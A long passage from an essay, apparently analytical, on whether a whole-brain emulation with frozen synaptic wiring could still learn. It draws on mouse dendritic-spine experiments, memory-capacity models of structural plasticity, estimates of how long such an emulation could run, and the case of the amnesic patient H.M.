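| 120 | 42.3% | 13.5% |

Meanwhile, the trained mice lost more of their older spines than untrained mice did, and by day 16 the total number of spines was back to normal. So over two weeks the mice had replaced some old connections with new ones. An emulation with frozen wiring could weaken the old connections but couldn't grow new ones.

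Yang, Pan and Gan found much lower survival of new spines in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories* (2009). They trained mice on a rotarod, a rotating rod that speeds up as the animal tries to stay on. Two days of training produced extra new spines in the motor cortex, equal to roughly 5–7% of all spines there, in both young and adult mice. But more than three-quarters of the new spines vanished over the next two weeks, and only 2 of the 42 the researchers tracked remained after three months.

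The difference between 42% and 5% probably comes partly from method. Xu and colleagues compared photographs taken four days apart, so they missed any spine that came and went in between. Their mice also trained for 16 days. Yang and colleagues compared photographs taken two days apart. They too found that longer training preserved more of the new spines.

From their counts, Yang and colleagues estimated that new spines from two days of learning would make up about 0.04% of all the spines in a mouse's motor cortex or touch cortex at the end of its life. Across the cortex, that would still be about two million spines. The estimate relies heavily on extrapolation. It assumes that a small group of spines lasts 73–80 months on average, about twice as long as a mouse lives.

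The number of new spines that survive seems to matter more than the total number of new spines. Mice that kept more of the new spines from the first two days ran better on day 7 (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect). The total number of new spines on day 7 was almost unrelated to how well they ran (−0.13). But the loss of older spines predicted running speed just as well (0.94), so we can't tell from these correlations which change produced the skill, if either did.

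Both teams also found that mice could return to a learned skill without extra rewiring. After four months without practice, the mice that Xu and colleagues had trained did well on the reaching task from the first day, and their spines changed no more than those of untrained adults. When the researchers gave them a new task, handling strands of capellini pasta, spine formation rose again. An emulated pianist could therefore probably keep playing and practising old pieces but would have difficulty with new ones.

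The pattern extends beyond learning movements. *Dynamics of dendritic spines in the mouse auditory cortex during memory formation* (2013) reports that teaching mice to fear a sound briefly increased spine formation in the part of the cortex that processes sound, and some of the new spines persisted. When the sound and the unpleasant event came separately, the mice instead lost more spines than usual.

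In songbirds, spine turnover before the lesson may matter too. Young finches learn to sing by imitating an adult, and *rapid spine stabilization and synaptic enhancement at the onset* reports that birds with more spine turnover before they first heard a tutor later imitated the song better. Within 24 hours of hearing the tutor, the high-turnover birds' spines had stabilised and grown larger in a brain area that controls singing. If the turnover itself helped those birds learn, and was not merely a sign of a youthful brain, freezing the wiring could impair learning from the first lesson onward.

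### The first night's sleep

Rewiring continues for hours after practice ends, and some of it depends on sleep. In Gan's *Sleep promotes branch-specific formation of dendritic spines after learning* (2014), mice trained on the rotarod for about an hour. The researchers then let some sleep and kept others awake for seven hours by touching them gently.

New spines tended to gather on particular branches, so the researchers compared pairs of neighbouring branches and looked at the one in each pair that had grown more spines. Over the eight hours from the start of training, spine formation on those branches was 9.3% in the mice that slept and 4.9% in the mice that stayed awake. Neither a second training session nor a chance to sleep later made up the difference. The sleep-deprived mice had also improved less when tested one and five days after training.

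To check whether stress was responsible, the researchers gave a stress hormone to mice that were allowed to sleep, and it did not reduce their spine growth. But staying awake disturbs much else in the brain, possibly including the strengthening of existing synapses, so the experiment cannot isolate the contribution of new synapses.

During dreamless sleep, neurons that had been active while the mice ran became active again. When the researchers reduced this replay, fewer spines formed. An emulation with frozen wiring might also replay the day's activity during sleep, but this could only adjust existing connections.

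### Erasing the changed spines

In 2015, Haruo Kasai's group at the University of Tokyo tried to erase a skill by undoing the changes in the spines. *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* describes their tool, a light-sensitive version of Rac1, which is a protein that helps control spine shape. The researchers designed it to collect in spines that had recently formed or grown larger. Blue light made those spines shrink and left the others unchanged.

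After mice learned to run on a rotarod, researchers shone blue light on the motor cortex to shrink the spines that training had enlarged, and the mice lost the skill. Shrinking spines enlarged by a different movement task did not have this effect, so the light had not simply made the mice clumsy. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* reports that more than half of the spines that grew during a beam-walking task had not grown during rotarod training, while repeating a task enlarged the same spines again. According to the University of Tokyo, the changed spines were densely concentrated in 10–20% of the neurons, which suggested to Kasai that each memory has its own strongly connected circuit.

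*The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, a review, reports that the light disrupted the skill when applied immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later. The researchers think that by then the probe was marking spines that had grown spontaneously, so the light was hitting the wrong targets. If so, the result is not evidence that the memory had moved elsewhere by the second day.

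The experiment is strong evidence that the skill depended on changed synapses, but not that any of them had to be new. The probe labels both enlarged old spines and spines that have just appeared, so the whole skill could have been stored at the old ones. An emulation with frozen wiring could strengthen those synapses as well as a living brain can.

There is also some doubt about exactly what the light does to a given spine. *Transient Photoactivation of Rac1 Induces Persistent Structural LTP Independent of CaMKII* (Saneyoshi, Suematsu and Hayashi, 2025) reports that briefly activating Rac1 made spines in the hippocampus lastingly larger, the opposite of what Kasai's group found with repeated slow pulses in the motor cortex. Both results may be right, since the effect could depend on how long the activation lasts or where in the cell Rac1 is.

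### Blocking spine growth in the cortex

A better test would prevent new spines from growing while leaving old ones alone. The closest attempt concerns fear memories that last for weeks. A mouse's memory of the place where it received a shock depends at first on the hippocampus, but over the following weeks it comes to depend more on the cortex, including a region near the front called the anterior cingulate cortex. *The formation of recent and remote memory is associated with time-dependent formation* reports that spine growth follows the same order. Mice that spent seven minutes in a chamber and received five shocks grew extra spines first in the hippocampus, visible a day later, and only afterwards in the anterior cingulate cortex, visible on day 36.

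Vetere, Restivo and colleagues (2011), in *Spine growth in the anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for the consolidation*, interfered with that second wave using MEF2, a protein that switches genes on and off and holds back spine growth. Raising MEF2 activity in the anterior cingulate cortex during a critical period after training prevented the extra spines from growing, and the mice later failed to show the memory. Raising it after that period had no such effect. This suggests that extra MEF2 didn't simply stop the region from working, since that should have harmed recall at the later time too.

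However, MEF2 does more than limit spines. In other experiments on mice, raising it elsewhere in the brain also disrupted new memories, but researchers could rescue them by stopping synapses from withdrawing their AMPA receptors. So extra MEF2 may harm memory partly by weakening existing synapses, an effect that frozen wiring would not have. The result from Vetere and colleagues is still the best reason to think that lasting memories need new connections, but it would be more decisive if the surviving synapses had clearly been able to strengthen as usual.

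### Memories that outlast the missing spines

The hardest result to reconcile with this account comes from engram cells, the neurons that are active when an animal learns something and whose later activity brings the memory back. After fear conditioning, engram cells in part of the hippocampus normally gain synapses, and their synapses become stronger. Blocking protein synthesis just after learning prevents both changes, according to *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*.

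Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, found that this did not erase the memory. The drugged mice showed little fear when they returned to the chamber where they had received shocks, but when the researchers activated the engram cells with light, the mice behaved as if they remembered. Engram cells in one part of the hippocampus also kept their preferential connections to engram cells in the next part. The researchers concluded that the memory is stored in the pattern of connections among these cells, and that the usual increase in the number and strength of synapses lets ordinary cues retrieve it.

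Whether an emulation could store memories in this way depends on where the pattern came from. It could if learning had picked out connections that already existed, but not if the cells had formed new connections before the drug took hold or in spite of it. Unlike in the drugged mice, an emulation's existing synapses could still grow stronger, which might allow ordinary cues to recall the memory. Its operators could also switch on neurons in software, as the researchers did with light, but they would first have to know which ones.

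It is hard to separate the effects of synapse strengthening and spine growth in these cells. The same review describes mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease whose engram cells don't gain spines during learning and whose memory is impaired. When researchers artificially strengthened the engram cells' synapses, both the spines and the memory recovered. The spines might have restored the memory, or the strengthening might have restored it and produced the spines as a by-product.

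More recent work suggests that the new wiring may not take the expected form. Uytiepo and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct the connections of neurons that had taken part in learning. These neurons had more boutons that each contacted several spines, which would let one axon reach additional targets without building new boutons. But the neurons were not especially likely to connect with one another, which fits poorly with Ryan and colleagues' account and with an experiment cited in *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, in which fear conditioning made synapses between engram cells larger and more numerous. The reconstruction shows a brain after learning, so it does not establish whether the memory needed the extra contacts. If it did, freezing the wiring would be a problem,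 because each additional spine on an old bouton is still a new synapse.

### One hour, one day and one month

After an hour, an emulation with frozen wiring would probably remember about as much as the original person would have. For example, it should be able to discuss a family quarrel it heard about at the start of the hour. Changes at existing synapses begin within seconds, and animals given protein-synthesis blockers often remember well an hour after learning, even though the drugs disrupt much that the emulation would keep. Mice may already have new spines by then, but no experiment shows that memory depends on them so early.

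The prediction for one day is the least certain. By then, a mouse that has learned something new has slept and grown extra spines, and experimenters can still undo a skill by shrinking the spines that recently changed. An emulation would have strengthened synapses but no new ones, and nobody has cleanly tested an animal in that condition. The emulation would probably remember the main events of the previous day. It might improve less overnight after a first juggling lesson, just as the sleep-deprived mice improved less on the rotarod. One man loses new memories after about 90 minutes, so human memory can fail well within a day, but his case does not show that missing synapses are the cause.

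By one month, failures are much more likely. In mice, practice has by then replaced some old connections with new ones, and fear memories have begun to depend on a part of the cortex that grows new spines. An emulation would have only the connections in its scan, so how much it could learn would depend on how much those connections can store. These changes might be slower in people, whose memories can take years to consolidate, so some losses that appear within weeks in a mouse might take much longer to appear. An emulated pianist who took up the violin on the first day might improve over several lessons and then stall, while still playing the piano as well as ever.

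## How much could an emulation learn on fixed connections, and for how long?

Fauth and colleagues point out that a missing synapse is guaranteed to be equivalent to one of zero strength only at a single moment. Frozen wiring could therefore limit an emulation even if its existing synapses can still change. A small calculation shows why the equivalence may not last.

Suppose a synapse gains 0.1 in strength each time the neurons on both sides of it fire together:

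new w = w + 0.1c

Here w is the strength of the connection, and c is 1 if a synapse exists and 0 if it does not. Suppose two networks both start with w = 0, but c = 1 in one and c = 0 in the other. They respond identically to the first input. After five joint firings, w is 0.5 in the network with the silent synapse and still 0 in the network without it.

The argument would work if every neuron already had a synapse onto every other, but most pairs of neurons in the cortex are not directly connected. Knoblauch and Sommer (2016), in *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex*, consider a macrocolumn, a block of cortex about a millimetre across with roughly 100,000 neurons. The chance that one neuron in it has a synapse onto another is only about 10%. An emulation could link an unconnected pair through other neurons. If the wiring were random, about 1,000 neurons (100,000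 × 0.1 × 0.1) would receive signals from the first neuron and send signals to the second. But each of them would also receive signals from about 10,000 others, so strengthening these routes for one memory would disturb many other memories.

Frozen wiring has one small advantage for learning. A living brain tends to lose synapses that have become very weak, but the emulation would keep them and could strengthen them again later.

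### How much information the wiring holds

Even a living brain cannot easily connect two neurons unless an axon of one passes within about two micrometres of a dendrite of the other, because a new spine is only about that long. *Geometry and Structural Plasticity of Synaptic Connectivity* (Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii, 2002) calls every such place a potential synapse, whether or not it already holds a real one. The filling fraction, f, is the share of potential synapses that are real.

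They estimated f from anatomy by imagining a cylinder around each dendrite, with a radius of one spine length. Any axon that enters the cylinder could form a synapse there. If the axons run in all directions, then

f = 2 / (π s L b n)

where s is the spine length, L is the total length of one neuron's dendrites, b is the average distance between boutons along an axon, and n is the number of neurons per unit of volume. In mouse cortex, s is 0.002 mm, L is 3.5 mm, b is 0.0045 mm and n is 78,000 per cubic millimetre, which gives f = 0.26. For two regions of the rat hippocampus they found 0.22 and 0.34. They also studied macaques, but not humans.

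A low filling fraction leaves more room for choice. Three synapses with four possible places to go can form 4 different patterns, but with ten places they can form 120. For large numbers of synapses, the choice can record at most

H = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

bits per potential synapse, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Knoblauch and Sommer use a filling fraction of 0.2 for the cortex. H is then 0.46 + 0.26, or 0.72 bits per potential synapse. Only one potential synapse in five is real, so this comes to 0.72 / 0.2 = 3.6 bits per actual synapse.

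Stepanyants and colleagues describe this kind of count as an upper bound. The brain would store less information in its wiring if, for instance, neighbouring axons carried nearly the same signal, because swapping one for the other would then record almost nothing.

The strength of a synapse can hold information too. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) searched detailed images of rat hippocampus for places where one axon had made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so they should be equally strong if the brain sets strength precisely. The researchers used the size of the spine head as a measure of strength. Within a pair, the sizes typically varied by only about 8% of their average, although spine heads overall differed by a factor of 60. At that precision,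 the full range contains about 26 distinguishable sizes, so the strength of one synapse could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

Bartol and colleagues call 26 distinguishable synaptic strengths a minimum, since errors in their measurements may hide finer differences. (The "upper bound" in their title refers to how much synapses vary.) But a network may not be able to use all of this precision. Synapses often fail to release their chemical messenger, so a single signal isn't enough to determine a synapse's exact strength. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one signal in ten would have to average over about 1,300 signals to reach the precision they measured.

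By these estimates, the choice of wiring accounts for 3.6 of the 8.3 bits per synapse, or a little over 40%. The total is rough because it adds a maximum to a minimum and assumes that wiring and strength vary independently. The scan would preserve the 3.6 bits, including whatever the person had learned by rewiring over a lifetime, but freezing the wiring would make them read-only. The emulation could still rewrite the 4.7 bits held in strength.

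### Storing memories without rewiring

Stored information is useful only if the network can recall it, and models of recall are less favourable to frozen wiring. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) starts from a classic model in which a memory is a group of neurons that fire together. Each synapse is either off or on, and switches on when a memory activates the neurons on both sides of it. When a cue later activates part of the group, the other neurons in it fire if enough signals reach them through synapses that are on.

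Effectual connectivity is the fraction of the synapses a memory needs that exist and are switched on. With fixed wiring, a new memory gets about 10% of the synapses it needs in a macrocolumn, because the wiring formed before the memory did. Rewiring can raise that figure without increasing the total number of synapses. Unused synapses disappear, new ones appear at random, and those that land in useful places stay. The limit is then about 50%, because only about half the neuron pairs in a macrocolumn are close enough to connect.

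Knoblauch and Sommer calculated how many memories a macrocolumn could store while keeping errors in recall to about 1% of the group's size:

| Neurons per memory | Fixed wiring | With rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 0 | About 800,000 |
| 500 | About 13,000 | About 45,000 |

They chose group sizes of 50 and 500 because estimates for the entorhinal cortex, a memory area next to the hippocampus, fall in that range. Small groups do badly without rewiring because too few of their members are connected to each other. In a group of 50 with 10% connectivity, each neuron receives signals from about 5 of the other 49, and about 12% receive signals from two or fewer. Neurons outside the group can easily receive that many through synapses that other memories have switched on. At 50% connectivity, each member receives signals from about 25 others, which makes it easy to distinguish from neurons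 outside the group.

The table probably makes frozen wiring look worse than it would be in an emulation, whose synapses would have many possible strengths. Knoblauch and Sommer also examined an idealised network with finely graded strengths and fixed 10% wiring, which stored up to about 0.25 bits per synapse. An improved on-off network with rewiring stored 0.5 to 0.6 bits. Rewiring therefore more than doubled the capacity per synapse, but this difference is far smaller than the one in the table, between 0 and 800,000 memories.

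The models also store random patterns, but much of what people learn is not random. Learning that a colleague has moved to another office links a familiar person to a familiar place, and the neurons involved may already have useful connections. The emulation might also record a new memory in whichever neurons happened to be connected. Learning to read Arabic would be a harder test because it requires many new associations between shapes and sounds.

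Rewiring also helps in other kinds of models. In *Structural Plasticity Denoises Responses and Improves Learning Speed*, Spiess, George and colleagues (2016) simulated a network of spiking neurons that learned how several inputs were related. They found that rewiring made the network's responses less noisy and its learning faster.

### When new learning reuses old synapses

An emulation of an adult would start with synapses that already hold decades of memories. Because it could not grow new synapses, it would have to store new memories partly by changing the existing ones.

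What happens next depends on the rule for changing strengths. In the on-off model, synapses never switch back off. A network with fixed wiring recalls nearly everything until it reaches its limit, and then a few extra memories can ruin its recall of all the others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Knoblauch and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with populations of 1,000 neurons that learned 25 blocks of memories in turn. When they allowed rewiring, the early memories survived and the network gradually lost its ability to store new ones, because each memory used up synapses that could otherwise have moved. The two runs aren't directly comparable, since the fixed network had to learn 12 memories per block and the rewiring network only four, but they show that rewiring can change which memories are affected when space runs out.

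Real synapses can weaken as well as strengthen, so an emulation would be more likely to suffer gradual overwriting, in which each new memory alters some of the synaptic strengths that older ones depend on. If each new memory changed a random 1% of the synapses that hold an old one, 37% of those synapses would be unchanged after 100 new memories (0.99 to the power of 100), and only 5% after 300. The 1% figure is invented, but the example shows how an emulation could lose its childhood memories through ordinary learning, without losing any connections.

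Builders could slow the loss by making synapses harder to change the longer they had kept their strength. Knoblauch and colleagues find that models of this kind only postpone the problem. Old memories still fade exponentially if even the most durable synapses decay a little, and the network eventually fills up again if those synapses never decay. A living brain also has limited space, but rewiring lets it use idle synapses before it has to overwrite occupied ones.

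The model with rewiring also predicts that recent memories are the most fragile. Early memories form while many synapses are still free to move, so they reach a higher effectual connectivity than later ones. When Knoblauch and colleagues switched off half the neurons in one population, the most recent memories were impaired most. Scan errors might act like a mild version of this injury, so an emulation could remember its schooldays well but the year before the scan poorly. Anything it learned after the freeze could be even more fragile.

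### Practice with gaps

People usually learn more from two ten-minute sessions with a gap between them than from one twenty-minute session. Knoblauch and colleagues explain this spacing effect by rewiring. If learning a list of words needs 1,000 connections and the brain already has 100 of them, the first session quickly strengthens those 100, and continuing it achieves little more. During the gap, random rewiring might create another 60, which the second session would then strengthen. With frozen wiring, the second session would have only the same 100 connections to strengthen.

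In Knoblauch and Sommer's simulation, four short sessions produced much higher effectual connectivity than one long session with the same total practice. They then compared the theory with an internet experiment by Cepeda and colleagues, in which people learned facts, reviewed them up to 105 days later and took a test between 7 and 350 days after that. As the gap before the review grew, test scores first rose and then fell. The model reproduced this pattern, but not the finding that the best gap is longer when the test is further away. Knoblauch and Sommer report from preliminary simulations that mixing fast-changing and slow-changing synapses would fix this.

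The spacing effect has other possible explanations. The learner's surroundings and state of mind differ more between sessions held far apart, which may provide more cues for recall. Chemical processes inside existing synapses may explain the benefit of gaps lasting minutes. An emulation with frozen wiring would keep both mechanisms. But if rewiring matters as much as Knoblauch and colleagues think, the emulation should gain much less than the original person from spreading practice over days or weeks.

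### Old memories without turnover

Synapses in a living brain keep disappearing, a problem that freezing the wiring would solve. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures* cites daily spine turnover in adult rodents of up to 5% in motor cortex and 15% in sensory cortex. If every spine had a 5% chance of disappearing each day, only 21% would be left after 30 days. Yet mice can still perform a learned skill after months without practice.

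Fauth and colleagues describe several possible explanations. A core of long-lived synapses may hold the memory while the rest come and go, although they cite Mongillo and colleagues (2017), among others, as evidence that this cannot be the whole explanation. Two neurons may also share several synapses and replace them one at a time, so the connection outlasts any one synapse. Or a memory may need only enough strong connections within a group of neurons, regardless of which ones are strong. Under any of these explanations, an accurate scan would capture a working set of synapses, and freezing would keep that set from being lost.

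Old memories would still not be completely safe. Spines grow and shrink even without activity to cause it, and larger spines tend to have stronger synapses. If the builders included these fluctuations, the synaptic strengths that store an old memory would slowly drift. In models that Fauth and colleagues review, reactivating a memory during sleep repairs such damage, partly by adding synapses. The emulation could only restrengthen existing synapses. If the builders left the fluctuations out, old memories would not drift in this way, but they could still be overwritten.

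Freezing the wiring might also slow representational drift, the gradual change in which neurons respond to a given thing while memory and behaviour stay much the same. It would probably not stop the drift, because some models produce it through changes in connection strength alone.

### Keeping activity in range

An emulation with frozen wiring would also lack homeostatic rewiring, which helps keep a living brain's activity near its usual level. This rewiring is slow. Fauth and colleagues report that neurons grow new spines when researchers block their activity for more than eight hours.

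The emulation would have other ways to compensate. Neurons can strengthen or weaken all their incoming synapses together, a process called synaptic scaling, which requires no new connections. If a neuron that normally fires five times a second loses half its inputs, it may return to that rate by doubling the strength of the remaining synapses, but it now responds only to the inputs it has left. A living neuron could gain synapses from other nearby axons and regain some variety of input. In computer models of brain injury, neurons cut off from their usual inputs recover partly because connections grow in from healthy neighbouring regions.

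This matters most if the emulation's senses or body work badly. Poor simulated eyes, for example, could leave the visual cortex too quiet for days. A living brain would probably start to reorganise itself around the fault, whereas a frozen one would keep its original connections. That could make things worse until the builders repaired the eyes, but the person might then see normally again.

Freezing would also remove one source of instability. Neurons that fire together strongly can form extra synapses with each other, which makes them more likely to fire together and form still more. Fauth and colleagues warn that this loop could run out of control unless something limits it. Strengthening existing synapses can cause a similar loop, so the emulation would still depend on synaptic scaling and inhibition. Nobody knows whether a human brain model would be more or less stable overall without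 rewiring.

### How long it could run

The eight-hour figure is how long experimenters had to block activity before neurons grew spines in response, so a disturbed emulation would begin to miss that response after roughly eight hours. If its activity stayed normal, nothing in particular would happen at that point. The hours are measured in the emulation's own time, so an emulation running at ten times natural speed would reach eight hours in 48 minutes of real time.

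The capacity models do not give a time limit either, because they limit only how much the emulation can learn. If it can store K new memories before its recall suffers, and it stores r a day, it has K/r days. In the on-off model, K is between about 0 and 13,000 for a macrocolumn with fixed wiring, depending on how many neurons each memory uses. If K is 13,000, the column would last 130 days at 100 new memories a day, but only 13 days at 1,000. These figures assume the column starts empty, and nobody knows how many memories a person stores in one column per day. The possible answers range from no time to several months, so the models are not enough to establish that any particular period is safe.

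They do imply that an emulation would run longer if it learned less. An emulation that translated from a language it already knew would overwrite less than one learning a new language, and might last much longer. The Roadmap's allowance of a few days is little help here because it covered only the absence of new neurons.

There is no clear reason to expect frozen wiring to make an accurately scanned emulation with normal input break down in the first few hours. After that, its operators would have to watch for trouble, for example by checking its average neural activity and regularly asking about its distant past to detect whether old memories are being overwritten. Researchers could better estimate how long an emulation would last by freezing an emulated mouse's wiring and recording when it began to fail at tasks that living mice with the same training could still do.

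## What does the case of H.M. show?

A brain operation at 27 left Henry Molaison almost unable to form lasting new memories of facts and events. Nearly 100 researchers had studied him by 2002, and he was known as H.M. to protect his identity until he died in 2008. He kept his intelligence and much of his memory of the past but could add very little to it, which makes him an obvious comparison for an emulation that cannot learn normally. The comparison has a serious limit, however, because the rest of his brain could still change its wiring.

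### The operation

Molaison had minor epileptic seizures from the age of ten and major ones from his mid-teens. In the 11 years before surgery he had more than 50 major convulsions a year, despite near-toxic doses of medication (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968, *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*). Eventually he could no longer work. His family doctor sent him to William Scoville, a neurosurgeon who had been removing parts of the temporal lobes in psychiatric patients. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that Scoville had noticed that two psychotic women with epilepsy had fewer seizures after this surgery.

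Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, called the operation on Molaison "frankly experimental". On 1 September 1953, Scoville recorded from electrodes on and inside both temporal lobes to find where the seizures began. He found no such place, and removed tissue from the inner side of both lobes. He took out most of the amygdala (which is involved in emotion), the front part of the hippocampus, and nearly all of the entorhinal cortex, which relays signals from the rest of the cortex to the hippocampus.

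The surgery helped with the epilepsy. Over the next 14 years Molaison had a major convulsion only about once every two or three years. But in the days after the operation he could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

To find the cause of H.M.'s memory loss, Scoville and Milner compared him with nine of Scoville's other patients. Every patient whose surgery had damaged the hippocampus and the tissue next to it on both sides had some memory loss. A woman who had lost only tissue in front of the hippocampus had an excellent memory, and another who had lost the hippocampus on one side had no lasting impairment. Scoville had never removed the hippocampus alone, so the comparison could not rule out that damage to the adjacent tissue contributed to the memory loss.

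### What the post-mortem found

For decades, the only record of what Scoville removed was his own estimate that he had reached 8 cm back from the tips of the temporal lobes. Brain scans in the 1990s suggested that he had removed less. Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues later froze the brain and cut it into 2,401 slices over 53 hours, photographing it before each cut (*Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning*, 2014). The three-dimensional model they built from the photographs settled the matter, showing that the damage extended 5.4 cm on the left and 4.4 cm on the right.

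About two cubic centimetres of H.M.'s hippocampus remained on each side, and its neurons looked healthy. Hughes (2014), in *After Death, H.M.'s Brain Uploaded to the Cloud*, puts this at roughly half of the original. The entorhinal cortex had only about 2% of its normal volume left on one side and 6% on the other. Annese and colleagues suggest that this loss, which cut the surviving hippocampus off from most of its input, harmed his memory more than the removal of the front of the hippocampus did.

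If so, Molaison's amnesia was largely a wiring fault. The builders of an emulation could cause something similar if their scan captured every cell of the hippocampus but misread the connections leading into it. Nobody knows whether Molaison's remaining tissue did anything useful. Hughes quotes the neuroscientist Menno Witter, who thinks it may have kept some links to the brainstem and other areas outside the cortex, but could not say what it might have contributed.

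The slices also showed damage elsewhere, including a small scar in the left frontal lobe that Annese believes Scoville very likely made during the surgery, according to UC San Diego's *H.M.'s Brain Yields New Evidence*. The cerebellum had shrunk, probably because of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, and that may explain why Molaison always moved slowly. Lesions in the white matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, probably came from high blood pressure late in life. Hughes reports that Molaison had severe dementia in his last decade. Tests from his old age may therefore make the effects of the operation look worse than they were.

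### Intelligence and short-term memory

Molaison's IQ was 104 just before the operation, 112 two years after it and 118 in 1962. Milner and colleagues think the rise may have come from having fewer seizures, since he had once had 12 minor attacks during a two-hour test session. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives later scores of 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71–72. He scored 67 in 1955 and 64 in 1962 on a separate memory scale, where the average is also 100.

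His perception was also good. Milner and colleagues showed him 44 chaotic black-and-white patterns, each containing a face, and asked for the person's sex and rough age. He got 40 right. Eight healthy men of about his age got between 33 and 39, and all of them took longer.

His language is more disputed, though he could hold a conversation. Milner and colleagues found that he could rephrase complicated sentences and understand jokes that depended on a double meaning. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* describes subtle language deficits and argues that his damaged cerebellum is unlikely to explain them. Other researchers have attributed the deficits to his limited schooling, or to slight damage to the cortex next to the area that Scoville removed.

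He could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which is low for someone of his intelligence but better than he had managed before surgery. Scoville and Milner found that he and two other severely amnesic patients could remember a three-figure number or a pair of unrelated words for several minutes if nobody interrupted them, but forgot it as soon as their attention moved to something else. Corsi, who later studied memory at McGill University, cites the same pattern in Molaison. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* puts the limit at about 30 seconds, presumably without continuous rehearsal.

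Within those limits, Molaison could adapt quickly. In a 1962 test, he had to sort cards by colour, shape or number, working out the rule from the examiner's responses while the examiner kept changing it. He completed all six stages without difficulty. He was unusually good at dropping an old rule, perhaps because he forgot it soon after it stopped working. When he finished, he thought he had used one rule throughout.

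### New facts and events

The tests that Molaison failed mostly depended on declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events that can be put into words. Half an hour after he once ate lunch with Milner, he could not name anything he had eaten or remember having had lunch. In April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. Examiners showed him photographs of 12 strangers and about 90 seconds later asked him to pick them out of 25 faces. He did poorly, and when he had a distracting task in between, he did no better than chance.

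Mazes showed how severe the problem was. Milner asked Molaison to find a hidden route across a board of metal bolts, with 28 choice points. People of similar age and intelligence learned it in fewer than 25 attempts, but he had not improved after 215. Milner and colleagues then covered part of the board, leaving eight choice points, and he still made little progress in 125 attempts. They shortened the route again until he could hold all of it in mind, and he learned it after 155 attempts. Six days after his last practice he still remembered much of this short route, but knowing it did not help him with the eight-choice version.

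H.M. could store new declarative information if it was simple and he met it often enough. In 1966 he drew an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for eight years, all after his operation. He drew it again in 1977, three years after moving out. He had walked through those rooms thousands of times, far more often than he had attempted any maze he was tested on.

He also learned a little public knowledge. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy on a coin and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated, but could not say who had succeeded him. In a test in 2000, he named 18 of 36 famous people from their photographs when researchers gave him parts of the names as hints, but he could not say why the people were famous or in which decade. Skotko and colleagues reported in 2004 that he could learn some crossword answers about events after his operation if he could link them to something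 he had known before it. An emulation that struggled to store new facts might also do best with facts that fit what it already knew.

H.M. did surprisingly well at recognising pictures. Researchers let him study colour photographs from magazines for 20 seconds each, and six months later he recognised them as well as healthy people who had seen each one for one second. He may have judged them by a feeling of familiarity, without remembering seeing them. Milner and colleagues suspected that the little he learned outside motor skills depended on tissue that Scoville had left behind.

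### Old memories

At first, Molaison's memories from well before the operation seemed intact. He talked about school, an early girlfriend and his first jobs. He seemed to have lost only memories from the last few years before surgery, such as the death of a favourite uncle. Later testing put the gap at 11 years.

Researchers also found that he remembered facts about his early life but few, if any, distinct episodes. According to Annese and colleagues' summary of later studies, he could not retrieve a single autobiographical event from before the operation. Suzanne Corkin, who worked with him for decades, once asked for his favourite memory of his mother, and he replied that she was just his mother. He knew which town his father came from, but could not describe a specific event involving either parent.

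One explanation is that re-experiencing an event always requires the hippocampus, however old the memory is. Another is that the episodes faded over the decades between the operation and the tests, and ageing may have contributed. The first explanation would not apply to an emulation with frozen wiring, which would still have the hippocampus from its scan. The emulation could therefore probably describe its wedding day in more detail than Molaison could describe a childhood Christmas.

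### Skills and priming

Procedural memory is memory expressed in skilled performance, and much of Molaison's was intact. Milner first showed this in 1962. She asked him to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which is difficult at first because the reflection reverses some of the movements. According to *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, he improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done the task before and it did not even feel familiar. In a later study he retained the skill for nearly a year.

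H.M. showed the difference between the two kinds of learning in a single task, a maze he explored by touch. Across 80 attempts he made as many wrong turns as ever, because he could not remember the route. But he completed the maze faster and faster, so he had learned how to move the stylus. He also learned to correct his aim while wearing prism glasses, which an emulation with learning frozen probably could not do.

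Priming, in which encountering something once makes it easier to process later, was also mostly normal in Molaison. If he had recently read the word "episode", he was more likely to complete "epi-" as "episode" than as "epic", even when he did not remember reading it. This worked only with words he already knew. Reading a word aloud did not help him complete it a minute later if the word had entered the dictionary after 1965.

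In another test, Milner and colleagues showed him sketchy fragments of 20 drawings, then added detail until he recognised each object. He made 21 errors. An hour later he repeated the test, with no memory of the first attempt, and made only 11. Healthy men of his age cut their errors by 78% on average, compared with 48% for him, but they had the advantage of remembering which objects were in the set, so they could try out the names.

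*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that such experiments do not cleanly separate skill from knowledge. Before each mirror-drawing session, the experimenter told Molaison what to do, and he used those instructions while he drew. The objection is fair, but practice could still improve his performance without his remembering it. An emulation might also need fresh instructions every morning and still become more skilled, provided that something in it could change.

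### Daily life and work

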